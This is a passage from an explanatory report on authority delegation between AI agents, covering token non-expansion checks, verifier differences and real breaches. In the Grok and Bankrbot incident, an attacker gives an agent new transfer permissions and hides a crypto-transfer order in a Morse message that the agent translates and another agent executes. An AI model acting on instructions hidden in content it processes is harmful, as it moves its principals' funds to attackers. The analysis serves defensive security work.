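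The Rust and Python versions may also evaluate policies differently. Verifying a chain with five delegations took 0.745 milliseconds in the Rust version and 0.447 in the Python version, although Rust programs are usually faster. Prakash attributes this to the Rust library evaluating policies more thoroughly. If so, one version might refuse a token that the other accepts, so a policy that needs the more thorough evaluation is a good candidate for a test.

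Zou and colleagues describe AgentRFC, a 2026 project that turns the written requirements of agent protocols into a formal model and checks them against 11 security principles. Going by their description, it could find a protocol that fails to require narrowing, or two protocols that become unsafe when combined. Developers would still need to test deployed software with widened tokens.

### Stolen tokens and broad permissions in known breaches

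Hasbini uses several real incidents to argue for stricter delegation, but the short accounts of them do not mention a child token that exceeded its parent.

In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers obtained OAuth tokens from an integration with Salesloft's Drift product. According to Hasbini, these gave them access to more than 700 customers' systems. The tokens were genuine, so comparing them with their parents would probably have found nothing wrong. Narrower permissions could have limited what the attackers reached, and faster revocation could have shortened the attack. Hasbini notes that Salesloft could not directly revoke access at each affected customer.

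Vercel, a web hosting company, disclosed a breach in April 2026. According to Hasbini, attackers compromised an application belonging to Context.ai, an AI tool with access to Google Workspace accounts, then used it to take over a Vercel employee's account and enter Vercel's internal systems. They again misused access that somebody had already granted. Refusing widened tokens would not have stopped them, because they were using the employee's own account.

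The third incident involved two AI agents and is harder to classify. In May 2026, an attacker sent a digital membership token to a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's agent. The membership gave Grok permission to make transfers through another agent, Bankrbot. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message containing an instruction to send three billion units of a cryptocurrency to the attacker. Grok translated the message, Bankrbot carried out the instruction, and the attacker gained about $200,000.

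In this case, Grok's own permissions expanded before it passed any authority on, and Bankrbot then acted within those permissions. A check comparing the child's authority with the parent's would have accepted the transfer, because the parent's authority was already too broad. The system lacked a rule about who could give Grok new permissions and a check on who had caused the transfer. Gallo's distinction between authority to perform an action and authority to cause it fits this incident better than non-expansion does.

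The closest reported case to a failure of non-expansion is still the workspace platform that Tallam describes. Its software failed to apply a narrower limit and fell back to a user's general access, so even there the fault did not come from a widened token.

These incidents are too few to show how often attackers use widened tokens. An attacker who can steal a broad token has no need to widen a narrow one, so widening may become more attractive as companies restrict what each agent receives. It could also be hard to notice afterwards. A payment service that never compares a child token with its parent would record a €600 payment under an €800 token as properly authorised. An investigator could tell that the token had been widened only if somebody had kept the parent.
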